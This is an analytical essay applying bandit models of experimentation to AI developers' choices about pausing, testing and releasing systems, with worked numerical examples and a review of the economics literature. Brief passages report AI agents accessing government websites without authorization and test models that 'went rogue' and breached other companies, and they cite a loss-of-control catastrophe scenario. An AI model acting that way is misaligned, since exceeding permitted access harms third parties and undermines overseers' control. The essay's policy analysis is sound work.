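# Does a safety-first developer slow a deployment race? Stopping rules and competition in bandit models

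## A developer, a risky policy and a signal that it is safe

A bandit model is a mathematical description of someone who repeatedly chooses between options, does not know how good one of them is, and learns by trying it. The early models had a single decision-maker, such as a doctor choosing between a familiar drug and a new one. Since the late 1990s, economists have put several decision-makers into the same model and let them watch one another, so each must consider what the others will find out and when.

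These models bear on a question that AI companies now face. If one company refuses to deploy a new kind of system until it has proof that the system is safe, will the others slow down, carry on as before, or speed up? They may feel less need to hurry while a competitor waits. But they also can't learn from that competitor's experience, and they may move sooner to take the market it leaves open.

AI companies have begun to hold systems back. In September, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later its competitor Anthropic, which makes Claude, postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the first and longest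 stage of building a model.

### The two-armed bandit

Bandit models are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe the standard problem, in which a player faces several such machines that may pay out at different rates. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, trace the problem to papers by Thompson in 1933 and Robbins in 1952, and set out the version that most work on competition uses. It has two arms. The safe arm gives a payoff that everyone knows in advance. The risky arm is either good or bad, and its quality never changes. The player can discover that quality only by using the risky arm for a while, which means giving up the safe payoff in the meantime.

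For an AI developer, the safe arm is the safe policy of holding a system back or continuing to sell an older one. The risky arm is the risky policy of deploying a new kind of system whose safety nobody has established. The developer's belief, p, is the probability it assigns to the risky policy being safe. While it experiments, it waits for a breakthrough signal, which can occur only if the risky policy is safe and therefore proves that it is. If the policy is safe, the signal arrives at an average rate of a times per developer per year; with a = 0.5, the average wait is two years. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built the model with this kind of signal that most later work extends.

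Applying the economists' model to AI deployment requires two changes. In the original, a bad risky arm has a lower payoff than the safe one, but an unsafe AI system can do damage, so the payoffs must include a loss. The breakthrough in the original is also the payoff, as when a research project succeeds. A developer can earn money from a deployed system for years without learning whether it is safe, so the model must separate the payoff from the signal of safety.

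### What silence does to a belief

Suppose N developers experiment at the same time, and the risky policy is either safe for all of them or unsafe for all of them. If it is safe, the chance that one of them receives the signal in a short interval dt is about N × a × dt. Over t years, the chance that none of them receives it works out at exp(-N a t). If the policy is unsafe the signal cannot arrive at all, and the chance of silence is 1. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what happened, then gives the belief after t silent years:

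p_t = p exp(-N a t) / [p exp(-N a t) + (1 - p)]

The probability that the policy is unsafe has the same denominator, with 1 - p on top. Dividing one by the other leaves the odds:

p_t / (1 - p_t) = [p / (1 - p)] × exp(-N a t)

Each year without a signal multiplies the odds that the policy is safe by exp(-N a). In a hypothetical example with one developer (N = 1), a signal rate of a = 0.5 per year and an initial belief of 0.5 that the policy is safe, the odds start at 1. After two years without a signal, the odds fall to exp(-1), or 0.37, and the belief falls to 0.27.

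On average, experimenting leaves the developer's belief that the policy is safe unchanged. Over those two years, the signal arrives with probability 0.32 and raises the belief to 1. With probability 0.68 it does not arrive, and the belief falls to 0.27. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average 0.5, the developer's initial belief.

In the formula, N and t appear only as a product, so two developers who experiment for one year end up with the same belief as one developer who experiments for two, provided that they share what they find. This simplifies the mathematics but rests on strong assumptions, which Hoelzemann and Klein make explicit. The quality of the risky option must be the same for every player, and each player must see the others' actions and results. Two AI companies with differently trained systems satisfy the first condition only in part, and companies that keep test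 results secret fail the second. In either case, a year without a signal from a rival's experiments is weaker evidence for a developer than a year without one from its own. The rule also depends on developers knowing the signal rate. A developer that overestimates the rate will treat the absence of a signal as stronger evidence than it is and become pessimistic too early.

Everything so far describes good-news learning, in which the only event that can arrive is a favourable one. Much of the evidence about machines comes from bad-news learning, in which the event is a failure and a year without one counts in the new technology's favour. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of aircraft makers replacing nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After a series of incidents in which people suspected the new batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus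 went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

If failures reach each developer at rate b when the policy is unsafe, and never when it is safe, silence multiplies the odds of safety by exp(+N b t). With the same invented numbers, and b = 0.5 in place of a, two years without a failure raise the belief that the policy is safe from 0.5 to 0.73. When both kinds of news can arrive, as in the general rule that Hörner and Skrzypacz give, the sign of a - b determines whether silence raises or lowers that belief. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, point out that the passage of time carries no information when the two rates are equal.

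A developer that has started on the risky policy gradually loses confidence under good news and eventually gives up, while under bad news it gains confidence and continues until something breaks. Under bad news, a clean record never amounts to proof that the policy is safe. In the example, the belief takes a little over nine years to reach 0.99, and it never reaches 1. A developer waiting for proof will therefore wait forever unless it chooses in advance a test that it will accept as sufficient.

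Keller and Rady also analyse the case in which a good machine sometimes breaks down, but less often than a bad one. One failure then does not prove that a machine is bad, and a user may reasonably keep using it. This case seems closer to AI. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, as Beaumont reported, the company treated the incident as a reason to add safeguards, not as conclusive evidence against the technology.

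### Where the signal comes from

In the classic bandit, a player learns about the risky arm only by pulling it. If AI safety works like that, and the decisive evidence comes only from real users in real conditions, a developer that holds its system back out of caution also stops learning about it. If every developer holds back, time passes, no evidence of either kind arrives, and the belief does not change.

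Alternatively, the signal comes from in-house research, such as testing the system, trying to break it, or studying its internal workings. The developer then learns while it waits, so it can be both cautious and well informed.

Lizzeri and colleagues treat these as two ends of a scale. Their decision-maker has a unit of attention to devote to learning and must give at least a share α of it to the project currently in use. When α = 1, the decision-maker can learn only about the project in use, as with the slot machine. When α = 0, learning doesn't depend on use, so a policymaker can study a reform without enacting it. They prove that for any α below 1 the decision-maker ends up with the better project in the long run. When α = 1, a decision-maker who has switched to the safe option gets no further evidence about the risky one and may never discover that it was good. Even a little research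 outside deployment is enough to prevent this eventually, but the proof does not establish how long it takes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, apply a similar distinction to AI firms. A firm can learn by doing, which means scaling a technology up and seeing what happens, but it may not be able to reverse the step. It can also learn by waiting, which means holding the scale fixed while more evidence emerges, but this delays whatever good the technology would have done. In their model the two can interact, because some side effects show only after enough time has passed, and new findings can change what earlier ones meant. Waiting can also bring in evidence from outside the race. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), players learn from a background signal as well as from one another's experiments.

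Actual practice falls between the extremes. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, so the company learned something important without deploying the model publicly. But a test realistic enough to be informative may carry some of the risk of deployment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions models that went rogue and breached other companies during testing.

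Much of what follows depends on whether developers can learn from in-house research or only from deployment. Suppose two developers are experimenting and one refuses to deploy. If in-house research produces evidence, that developer can keep adding to the shared evidence, and N stays at 2. If only deployment produces evidence, N falls to 1, the rival learns at half its former speed, and the cautious developer can learn only from the rival's risky deployment.

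Waiting might also give a developer time to make a system safer, which the basic bandit model leaves out. In that model the quality of the risky arm is fixed from the start, so research can only reveal whether a system is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to relax this by letting a bad technology turn good at some rate, which they assume is slower when the technology is already in use on a large scale. Much of what companies call safety work is meant to make systems safer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic said it would use its delay to strengthen security and improve alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour accords with human values and intent.

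### Three meanings of a slower race

People who want to slow the AI race may want different things, and the models keep them apart.

One is that developers experiment less in total, meaning they put in less effort before they stop. The belief at which they stop measures this total. Under good news, a lower stopping belief means they have experimented more.

Another is slower experimentation, where developers may do just as much in the end but spread it over more years. For example, one developer working for two years does as much experimentation as two developers working for one year, but at half the speed. Keller and colleagues found that rivals who keep swapping roles can gather close to the efficient amount of information and still gather it too slowly.

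The last is fewer deployments before anyone knows whether the system is safe. This is probably what most people concerned about disasters have in mind, and it can conflict with the other two. If safety research happens in-house, doing more of it quickly may bring the signal sooner and leave fewer months in which a company is tempted to deploy without one. More and faster experimentation then accompanies fewer blind deployments. If a company can learn about safety only by deploying the system, it can't have both, because each experiment is itself a blind deployment.

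Anthropic's announcement in November combined several of these. Scripps News reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, pushed back the start of training by six weeks, and moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment. The pause on releases cuts early deployments, the training delay lowers speed, and the transfer of staff increases one kind of research, so whether the company "slowed down" depends on which of these is measured.

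### The safety-first developer

A safety-first developer does not deploy the risky policy before the breakthrough signal or a passed test, whatever its rivals do. This rule restricts only the developer's actions, not its fears or expectations. Several other kinds of cautious developer behave like it until circumstances change.

One of these simply fears disaster more. Suppose that deployment brings a gain of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 30 if it is not, and that the developer puts the probability that it is safe at 0.8 (these numbers are also invented). Deploying now is worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 30 = 2. A developer that counts the loss as 50 expects -2 and holds back. If the gain rises to 15, perhaps because a rival has left the market, the same developer expects +2 and deploys. The safety-first developer holds back in both cases. It would hold back even at a probability of 0.99, giving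 up an expected payoff of 9.6 if the gain were 10 and it counted the loss as 30.

*A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (2018) proves that a more risk-averse player in a two-armed bandit may be more willing to take the risky action, because trying it gives the player information that reduces later risk. If a developer can learn only by deploying, it could therefore have a reason to deploy early because it is risk-averse, but the safety-first rule does not allow it to do so.

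By contrast, a developer with a more pessimistic belief can be persuaded by evidence. If it puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.6, with the original gain of 10 and loss of 30, deploying is worth -6. But if an unsafe system would show failures at a rate of 0.5 a year, about 1.4 years of clean tests raise the belief to 0.75, where deploying breaks even. From then on, the developer may deploy because of a good test record, without proof that the system is safe.

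A developer that holds back a risky model may be doing so for profit rather than on principle. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, study two players whose safe options pay different amounts. In the equilibrium where each player experiments until the belief that the risky option is good falls to a fixed threshold, the player with the better safe option experiments less. They offer this as an explanation for why innovations often come from startups. A company with a profitable older model may hold back a new one for the same reason, and would stop holding back if the older model's profits disappeared.

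Neither company's recent conduct meets this standard. OpenAI said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which depends on what the company believes and doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. Anthropic delayed training for a set number of weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay reported, and gave as one reason that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei's reason makes restraint depend on what rivals do, and his promise to stop depends on a belief, whereas a safety-first developer in the strict sense allows itself neither exception.

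## When a single developer stops waiting

A developer with no rivals still has to decide how long to fund research before giving up, or how long to hold a finished system before releasing it. In the second case, a long period without news can favor release if the developer is watching for failures, but can count against release if it is waiting for proof of safety.

### Giving up on research

Suppose in-house research costs c a year, and a breakthrough signal would let the developer release a system worth a prize V. In a short interval dt the research costs c × dt. The signal arrives in that interval with probability p × a × dt, because the system has to be safe and the signal has to turn up just then. Research is worth continuing as long as

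p × a × V > c

Each year without a signal lowers p, which lowers the left side. Once the left side falls to c, another week of research is no longer worthwhile, and later weeks would be worth even less. The developer therefore stops its research permanently, unless it learns something from elsewhere.

Suppose the earlier developer, with a belief of 0.5 and a signal rate of 0.5, pays 1 a year for research in the hope of a prize of 10. It stops when its belief p satisfies p × 0.5 × 10 = 1, so p = 0.2. The odds then have to fall from 1 to 0.25, which takes ln(4) / 0.5, or 2.8 years. A safe system produces its signal within that time with probability 0.75, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. In another 12.5% of cases, the system is safe but the developer gives up before finding out.

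The developer accepts that error because avoiding it would cost too much. Without discounting, it earns an average of 1.6 after research costs if it stops at 2.8 years, compared with 1.1 if it stops after one year and 1.2 if it continues for five.

A larger prize makes the developer persist longer. With a prize of 20, it stops at a belief of 0.1, after 4.4 years, and succeeds 44% of the time. Either doubling or halving the signal rate makes it stop sooner. Doubling the rate to 1 also lowers the threshold to 0.1, because each year of research is more productive, but the belief falls faster when no signal arrives and reaches the threshold in 2.2 years. Halving the rate to 0.25 makes research so unproductive that it stops being worth the money at a belief of 0.4, which the developer reaches after 1.6 years.

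The discount rate does not appear in this rule because the developer pays the cost and has a chance at the prize in the same interval. A patient developer persists longer only if the prize is a stream of future profits, which it values more than an impatient developer would.

### Releasing after a clean record

Now suppose the system is finished and the developer is testing it. Tests expose failures only if the system is unsafe, at a rate of b per year. Release brings a gain V if the system is safe and a loss L if it is not. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 30, release breaks even when the developer puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.75.

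A developer that released at 0.75 would be throwing something away, namely the chance that another month of tests would expose a flaw. Waiting for a further interval dt costs it r × [pV - (1 - p)L] × dt, where r is the discount rate. This is the interest it loses by collecting the value of release later. In return, it avoids the loss L if a failure turns up in that interval, which happens with probability (1 - p) × b × dt. It should release when the two are equal:

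r × [pV - (1 - p)L] = (1 - p) × b × L

Rearranging gives the odds at which to release:

p / (1 - p) = (L / V) × (1 + b / r)

With b = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the developer releases once the odds that the system is safe reach 18 to 1, a belief of 0.947. A developer that starts with a belief of 0.8 reaches that threshold after three years of clean tests. The plan is worth 4.9 on average, compared with 2 for releasing at once, and has a 4.4% chance of releasing an unsafe system.

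This is an upper threshold because silence pushes the belief up. The research developer's belief starts above its threshold and falls until the developer quits, while the testing developer's belief starts below its threshold and rises until the developer releases, unless a failure first sends the belief to zero. If the testing developer's belief starts above the threshold, at 0.96 for example, further testing isn't worth the delay.

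A safety-first developer could adopt three clean years as its test and keep to it, while an ordinary developer would revise the standard whenever the stakes changed. If the gain from a safe release doubled to 20, the ordinary developer would need odds of only 9 and would release after 1.6 years.

### Adopting a technology sector by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman derive a similar rule for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). A planner decides when each sector should replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do serious harm in many of its uses. If such a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate, so each year without one makes the planner more confident that none is coming. If it arrives, the planner moves sectors back to the old technology where possible, but each sector has some probability of being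 stuck with the new one and its damage.

For each sector, the planner compares the extra output from switching today with the chance that the disaster arrives today and traps the sector, multiplied by the resulting loss. Sectors switch in order of how much harm the technology could do in them, from least to most. Adoption across the economy is therefore gradual, although each sector switches all at once.

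In their numerical example, the planner starts with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and, if one is, expects it to take 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Most of that adoption comes late, as putting these numbers into their formula gives 3% of sectors after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

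Adoption accelerates because expected damage is proportional to the remaining probability of disaster. Each time that probability halves, whether from 20% to 10% or from 4% to 2%, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage in the next sector. By the later halvings, the damage it accepts is already large, so doubling it brings in many more sectors.

Surprisingly, faster growth in the new technology can call for slower adoption. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. After 20 years, 5% of sectors should have adopted the faster-growing technology, compared with 3% for the slower-growing one, but after 40 years the shares are 30% and 78%. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. They assume that damage grows in step with the technology's capability, so being stuck with a fast-improving harmful technology is worse. Fast growth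 also places more of the benefits in the distant future, where a delay of a few years makes little difference. The first reason would weaken if a more capable system did no more damage than a less capable one.

Private firms adopt sooner than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, the social damage is four times a firm's output, but the firm counts only half of it. With the slower-growing technology, 92% of sectors would have switched after 30 years, compared with 29% under the planner.

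All of this assumes that the disaster comes to light at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption mainly as a simplification and acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or speed up learning.

### Releasing without the signal

Suppose instead that the developer has a finished system and is waiting for proof that it is safe. It can release now, wait for that proof (the breakthrough signal) however long it takes, or set a deadline and release then even without proof. Setting a deadline is never the best plan.

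Releasing now is worth pV - (1 - p)L. Waiting indefinitely is worth

p × V × a / (a + r)

The fraction a / (a + r) is the average discount on a payment that arrives at rate a. A developer that waits avoids the loss, because an unsafe system never produces the signal and so the developer never releases it. With the same gain and loss, a belief of 0.8, and a and r both equal to 0.1, releasing now is worth 2, as before. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, even though a safe system takes ten years on average to produce the signal.

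The compromise, with release after T years if no signal has come, is worth

p × V × a / (a + r) × [1 - exp(-(a + r)T)] + exp(-rT) × [p × exp(-aT) × V - (1 - p) × L]

The first part covers signals that arrive before T. The second covers release at T without proof. By T, only a fraction exp(-aT) of the safe systems are still unproven, but all of the unsafe ones are.

With the example's numbers, this simplifies to 4 - 6x + 4x², where x = exp(-0.1T). Immediate release corresponds to x = 1 and waiting forever to x = 0. The curve is U-shaped, so its highest point is at one end. Releasing immediately is worth 2, releasing after three years is worth 1.75, and releasing after ten years is worth 2.3. Never releasing without the signal is worth the most, at 4.

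Postponing release by a month delays both the gain from safe systems that have not yet been shown to be safe and the loss from unsafe ones. As signals arrive, the first group shrinks but the second does not, so if postponing is worthwhile this month, it will be more worthwhile next month. This holds even if the signal rate varies or is unknown.

A company that promised to look for proof for three years and then release regardless would therefore do worse than one that released immediately, and much worse than one that kept waiting. This compromise is still not the best choice if the developer has to pay for its research. At a cost of 0.2 a year, the developer in the example would still wait. After about 28 years without proof, its belief would fall to 0.2 and it would shelve the system, as the rule for giving up requires.

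Immediate release beats waiting when

p / (1 - p) > (L / V) × (1 + a / r)

In the example this means odds above 6, or a belief above 0.857. The formula is the same as for the developer with a clean record, with a in place of b. Both developers face the same kind of threshold, but when no news arrives, one developer's belief moves towards it while the other's moves away.

This determines how much a safety-first developer gives up by following the rule. At a belief of 0.8, a lone developer loses nothing, because it would wait for the signal anyway. At 0.95, releasing now is worth 8 and waiting only 4.75, so following the rule lowers its payoff by 3.25.

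### What moves the thresholds

The table shows the belief at which each invented developer stops research or decides to release, and how that belief changes when one condition is varied at a time. A lower number in the research column means the developer is more persistent, and a higher number in either release column means it is more cautious.

| Condition | Gives up research | Releases after clean tests | Releases at once without the signal |
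|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.20 | 0.947 | 0.857 |
| More patience (discount rate of 0.05, not 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| News arrives twice as fast | 0.10 | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Developer bears half the loss | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Withdrawal limits the loss to 10 | 0.20 | 0.857 | 0.667 |

Patience and faster news have the same effect on release, since both reduce the loss from waiting relative to what the developer learns. Faster tests raise the threshold for release but still shorten the wait. Doubling b cuts the testing period from 3 years to 2.1. In the example without the signal, the developer prefers to wait as long as its discount rate is below 0.3. With a discount rate of 0.1, it prefers to wait even if the signal would take almost 30 years to arrive on average.

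Liability and reversibility both enter through L. A developer that can withdraw an unsafe system quickly does less damage, so it can reasonably release sooner. A developer that bears only part of the damage also releases sooner, but others bear the rest. In the example, the developer releases at once if it bears less than two-thirds of the loss.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

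Making the developer pay for all the damage works only if the developer is as worried as the regulator. Suppose the gain is still 10 and the loss 30, but the regulator thinks the probability of safety is 0.8 and the developer thinks it is 0.9. The regulator would wait for the signal. The developer expects 6 from immediate release and 4.5 from waiting, so it releases immediately even though it would pay for all the damage. To make it wait, the regulator would have to charge at least 45 for damage of 30. If the developer's belief were 0.95, the charge would have to be at least 95, and the regulator doesn't know which belief the developer holds.

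*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this disagreement and adds a beta test, in which the developer first releases a system to a limited group. Testing on a larger group is more likely to produce information about harm, including harm to people who don't use the system, but it also does more harm. After the test, the developer can withdraw the system or release it to everyone.

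Left alone, the developer skips the test if the harm it expects to suffer is smaller than the price customers will pay. Otherwise it runs a test, choosing the size of the test group by weighing the value of being able to decide later against the immediate cost of each additional user. The group is never empty, because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that testing has no fixed cost and that the first few users are the most informative.

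A regulator making the same decision is less willing to release at once and tests on a smaller group, because it counts the harm to the whole population and expects more harm than the developer does. A charge equal to the actual damage would make their choices identical if they agreed about the risks, but a more optimistic developer expects a smaller bill and still releases too widely. The regulator could instead charge in advance based on its own estimate, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But it would have to ask developers what they believe, and they would exaggerate their fears to pay less.

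Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of people in the test, then approving or withdrawing the system according to the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's belief, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and will test on as many people as the limit allows. However, they judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right about the risks, the policy delays a good system.

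Bankruptcy weakens financial penalties further, since a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show that a developer protected by bankruptcy generally tests on more people than it should, even when it and the regulator agree about the risks. The regulator can still prevent this by limiting the size of the test.

They also point to a recent case: in April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, under the name Project Glasswing, to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely. They write that when they first presented their bandit model, many people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society.

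### When only release can teach

The rules for release assumed that evidence arrives while the developer waits. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". If he is right, developers have to release a product to get the evidence they need, which changes the case for waiting.

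*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model to compare learning that requires adoption with learning that does not. When learning requires adoption, the probability that a harmful technology is found to be harmful in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so it is zero with no adoption and one with full adoption. In what Gans calls lab learning, evidence of harm emerges at a fixed rate whatever the level of adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

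Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Write b for the benefit of full adoption in each period, d for the damage if the technology is harmful, m for the probability that it is harmful, and δ for the weight on the second period. (Here b is a benefit, not the failure rate used above.) Adopting fully in the first period brings b - md on average. If no harm appears, the planner continues and gains b again, and if harm appears it stops. The total is

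b - md + δ(1 - m)b

This is positive when m is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). The earlier gain of 10 and loss of 30 correspond to b = 10 and d = 40, since a harmful system still delivers its benefit of 10. With δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt if the probability of safety is above 0.61. Without the chance to learn, the threshold would be 0.75. When the probability is near 0.61, the planner expects to lose about 5.5 in the first period, but accepts that loss to learn what to do in the second.

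With lab learning, the planner has no such reason to adopt early. If adoption is reversible, the first-period decision stays at 0.75 even with the chance to learn.

Because the planner can't reverse what it adopts in the first period, it may do better with a partial launch, which lets it learn while limiting its losses. With the same numbers and a probability of safety of 0.8, the payoff in Gans's formula is highest when the planner starts with about 69% of the economy. If it couldn't learn from use, it would adopt everywhere at once. At a probability of 0.74, full adoption loses 0.4 a period on average, so a planner unable to learn wouldn't adopt at all, but starting with about 47% is worth 1.2 over the two periods. Learning from use therefore reduces first-period adoption when the planner is optimistic about safety and increases it when the planner is mildly pessimistic.

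A lone safety-first developer that can learn only from deployment cannot get the evidence its rule requires, because the rule forbids deploying without it. A small, reversible trial could produce that evidence, but the rule would forbid the trial too if it counted as deployment. A developer that adopts the rule therefore has to decide beforehand whether such a trial is a deployment or a test.

Gans does not claim that release is always the better way to learn about harm. Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves in the world as it did in the test, as with drugs or building materials. They are weaker where harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a test lasting a few weeks and still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

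### Pausing to make later systems safer

So far, waiting has changed only what the developer knows. A pause can also make later systems safer if the developer spends it on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when such a pause is worth taking. In Gan's model, an AI lab divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger systems and researching safety. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system by the same proportion.

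A month's pause yields knowledge but also means another month of exposure to the model the lab already has. The pause is worth taking when the knowledge gained, multiplied by all the danger still ahead, outweighs that extra exposure.

Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. The scenario puts the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, at 75% over that period. These figures are judgments, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5 to 10%.

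In this scenario, a pause is most valuable at the beginning, when the current model is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead. With safety research at its usual level, pausing increases the total danger from about month 16 onward, because the existing model is dangerous by then and the lab has few later steps left to make safer.

If the lab moves its capability research into safety for a year at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Pausing later could be better, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and early findings may not carry over to later systems. Gan finds that the delay matters much only if both conditions hold. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is month 9. Even then, pausing at month 9 cuts the probability by 48 percentage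 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

The best length for a pause of this type is either zero or the longest the lab can sustain. The choice about releasing without the signal is also all-or-nothing, but for a different reason. Here, a month of safety research lowers the danger of waiting and the danger ahead by the same proportion, so if the first month of a pause is worth taking, the next one is too.

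How much a pause can achieve depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the lab would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take about 17 months, and the lab has 30. The regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed in the scenario.

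If productivity is above 0.69, the lab has a plan that works. It spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

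If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing development can do harm because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. In the scenario, rules that reserve most computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The 12-month limit on delay represents the time a rival would need to catch up, and Gan keeps it fixed whatever the lab does.

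## Why shared findings slow experimentation

A developer with rivals can learn from their experiments as well as its own. Every experiment then helps all of them, but the developer that runs it bears the whole burden. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, brought this problem into the bandit literature. They treat information as a public good, which each player can use without leaving less for the others, so each would prefer that somebody else ran the experiments.

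The models in this section leave out competition for customers. Players see one another's actions and results immediately, and one player's success takes nothing away from another. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities in different places trying out the same new drug. If the drug never cures anyone when it is bad, all the authorities adopt it after the first cure anywhere.

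### Stopping alone and stopping together

In the model, the safe policy yields s a year. The risky policy yields nothing if it is bad. If it is good, it produces successes at rate a, worth g a year on average, where g is larger than s. The first success is the breakthrough signal. Each player can divide its effort between the two policies in any proportion.

At belief p, a year of experimenting costs a player s - pg in expected income. In return, the signal arrives at rate p × a and raises the player's income from s to g permanently, which is worth (g - s) / r today. A lone player stops when these are equal:

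p × a × (g - s) / r = s - pg

Solving for p gives the stopping belief:

p = rs / [rg + a(g - s)]

With r = 0.1, a = 0.5, s = 1 and g = 2 (again invented numbers), the player stops at a belief of 0.143. Experimenting at that belief lowers the player's immediate expected payoff by 0.71 a year. The signal would be worth 10, but it arrives at a rate of only 0.071 a year.

If N players maximise their combined payoff, a signal found by one of them is worth (g - s) / r to each. The left side of the equation is then N times as large, and the joint stopping belief is

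p = rs / [(r + Na)(g - s) + rs]

For two players the cutoff is 0.083. Keller and colleagues show that both should experiment at full effort until their belief that the policy is good falls to that level, and then stop together. If their belief starts at 0.5 and no signal comes, they stop after 2.4 years, having put in 4.8 years of effort between them. They would miss a good policy one time in eleven, whereas a lone player, who stops after 3.6 years, would miss it one time in six.

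### Why each player leaves the work to the other

Now suppose that each player cares only about its own payoff. Keller and colleagues look for Markov equilibria, in which each player's rule is a best reply to the others' rules. Each rule sets effort based only on the current belief, so a player cannot reward a rival for past work or punish it for shirking.

At a belief of 0.1, a player that experiments loses 0.8 a year. The chance of a signal is worth 0.5 a year to that player and 0.5 to its rival. Their combined gain of 1 exceeds the loss of 0.8, so they should continue, but neither will do so alone because its own gain is only 0.5.

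The players stop instead at 0.143, as a lone player would, because the last player still experimenting faces the same choice as a player with no rivals. If it finds the signal, it already knows everything and has no use for the rival's later experiments. If it doesn't, both players become more pessimistic, and the rival has even less reason to experiment.

In the equilibrium where all players follow the same rule, adding players doesn't change the total amount of experimentation. Two developers that couldn't observe each other would each put in up to 3.6 years of effort, for a total of up to 7.2. If they share their findings, they put in at most 3.6 years between them.

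The players also slow down long before they stop. Both work at full effort only while the belief is above 0.40. Below that, a player would rather wait if its rival is working hard, since the rival's work may produce the signal. Their efforts settle at a level where each player is indifferent between working and waiting. With the example's numbers, the formula that Keller and colleagues derive implies that each player devotes 22% of its effort to the risky policy at a belief of 0.3 and only 2.5% at 0.2.

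At these beliefs, two players together experiment less than one would alone. Without a signal, a lone player's belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in 2.8 years. The same fall takes 1.4 years for two players acting jointly, but 9.4 years for two who free-ride. The free-riders' effort then shrinks so fast that their belief approaches 0.143 without reaching it.

Even so, neither player would be better off without a rival. Keller and colleagues prove that a player's payoff never falls below a lone player's, because each can always ignore the other's findings and act as if alone. In the example, both players gain from sharing, but because of free-riding they miss out on nearly two-thirds of what they could have gained by cooperating.

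### Taking turns

Players can shorten this delay by taking turns. Keller and colleagues find equilibria in which both players experiment while they are optimistic, then one experiments while the other waits. In the most unequal of these equilibria, using the example's numbers, both players experiment until the belief falls to 0.405. One then continues alone until it reaches 0.377, and the other takes over until it reaches 0.143. The process takes 3.2 years.

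The swap is necessary. If one player stopped early and left the remaining experimentation to its rival, the early stopper would expect a free ride and so have the more valuable position. In this model, a more valuable position makes a player more willing to experiment. The early stopper would therefore keep experimenting at beliefs where it was supposed to have stopped, and its rival would stop instead.

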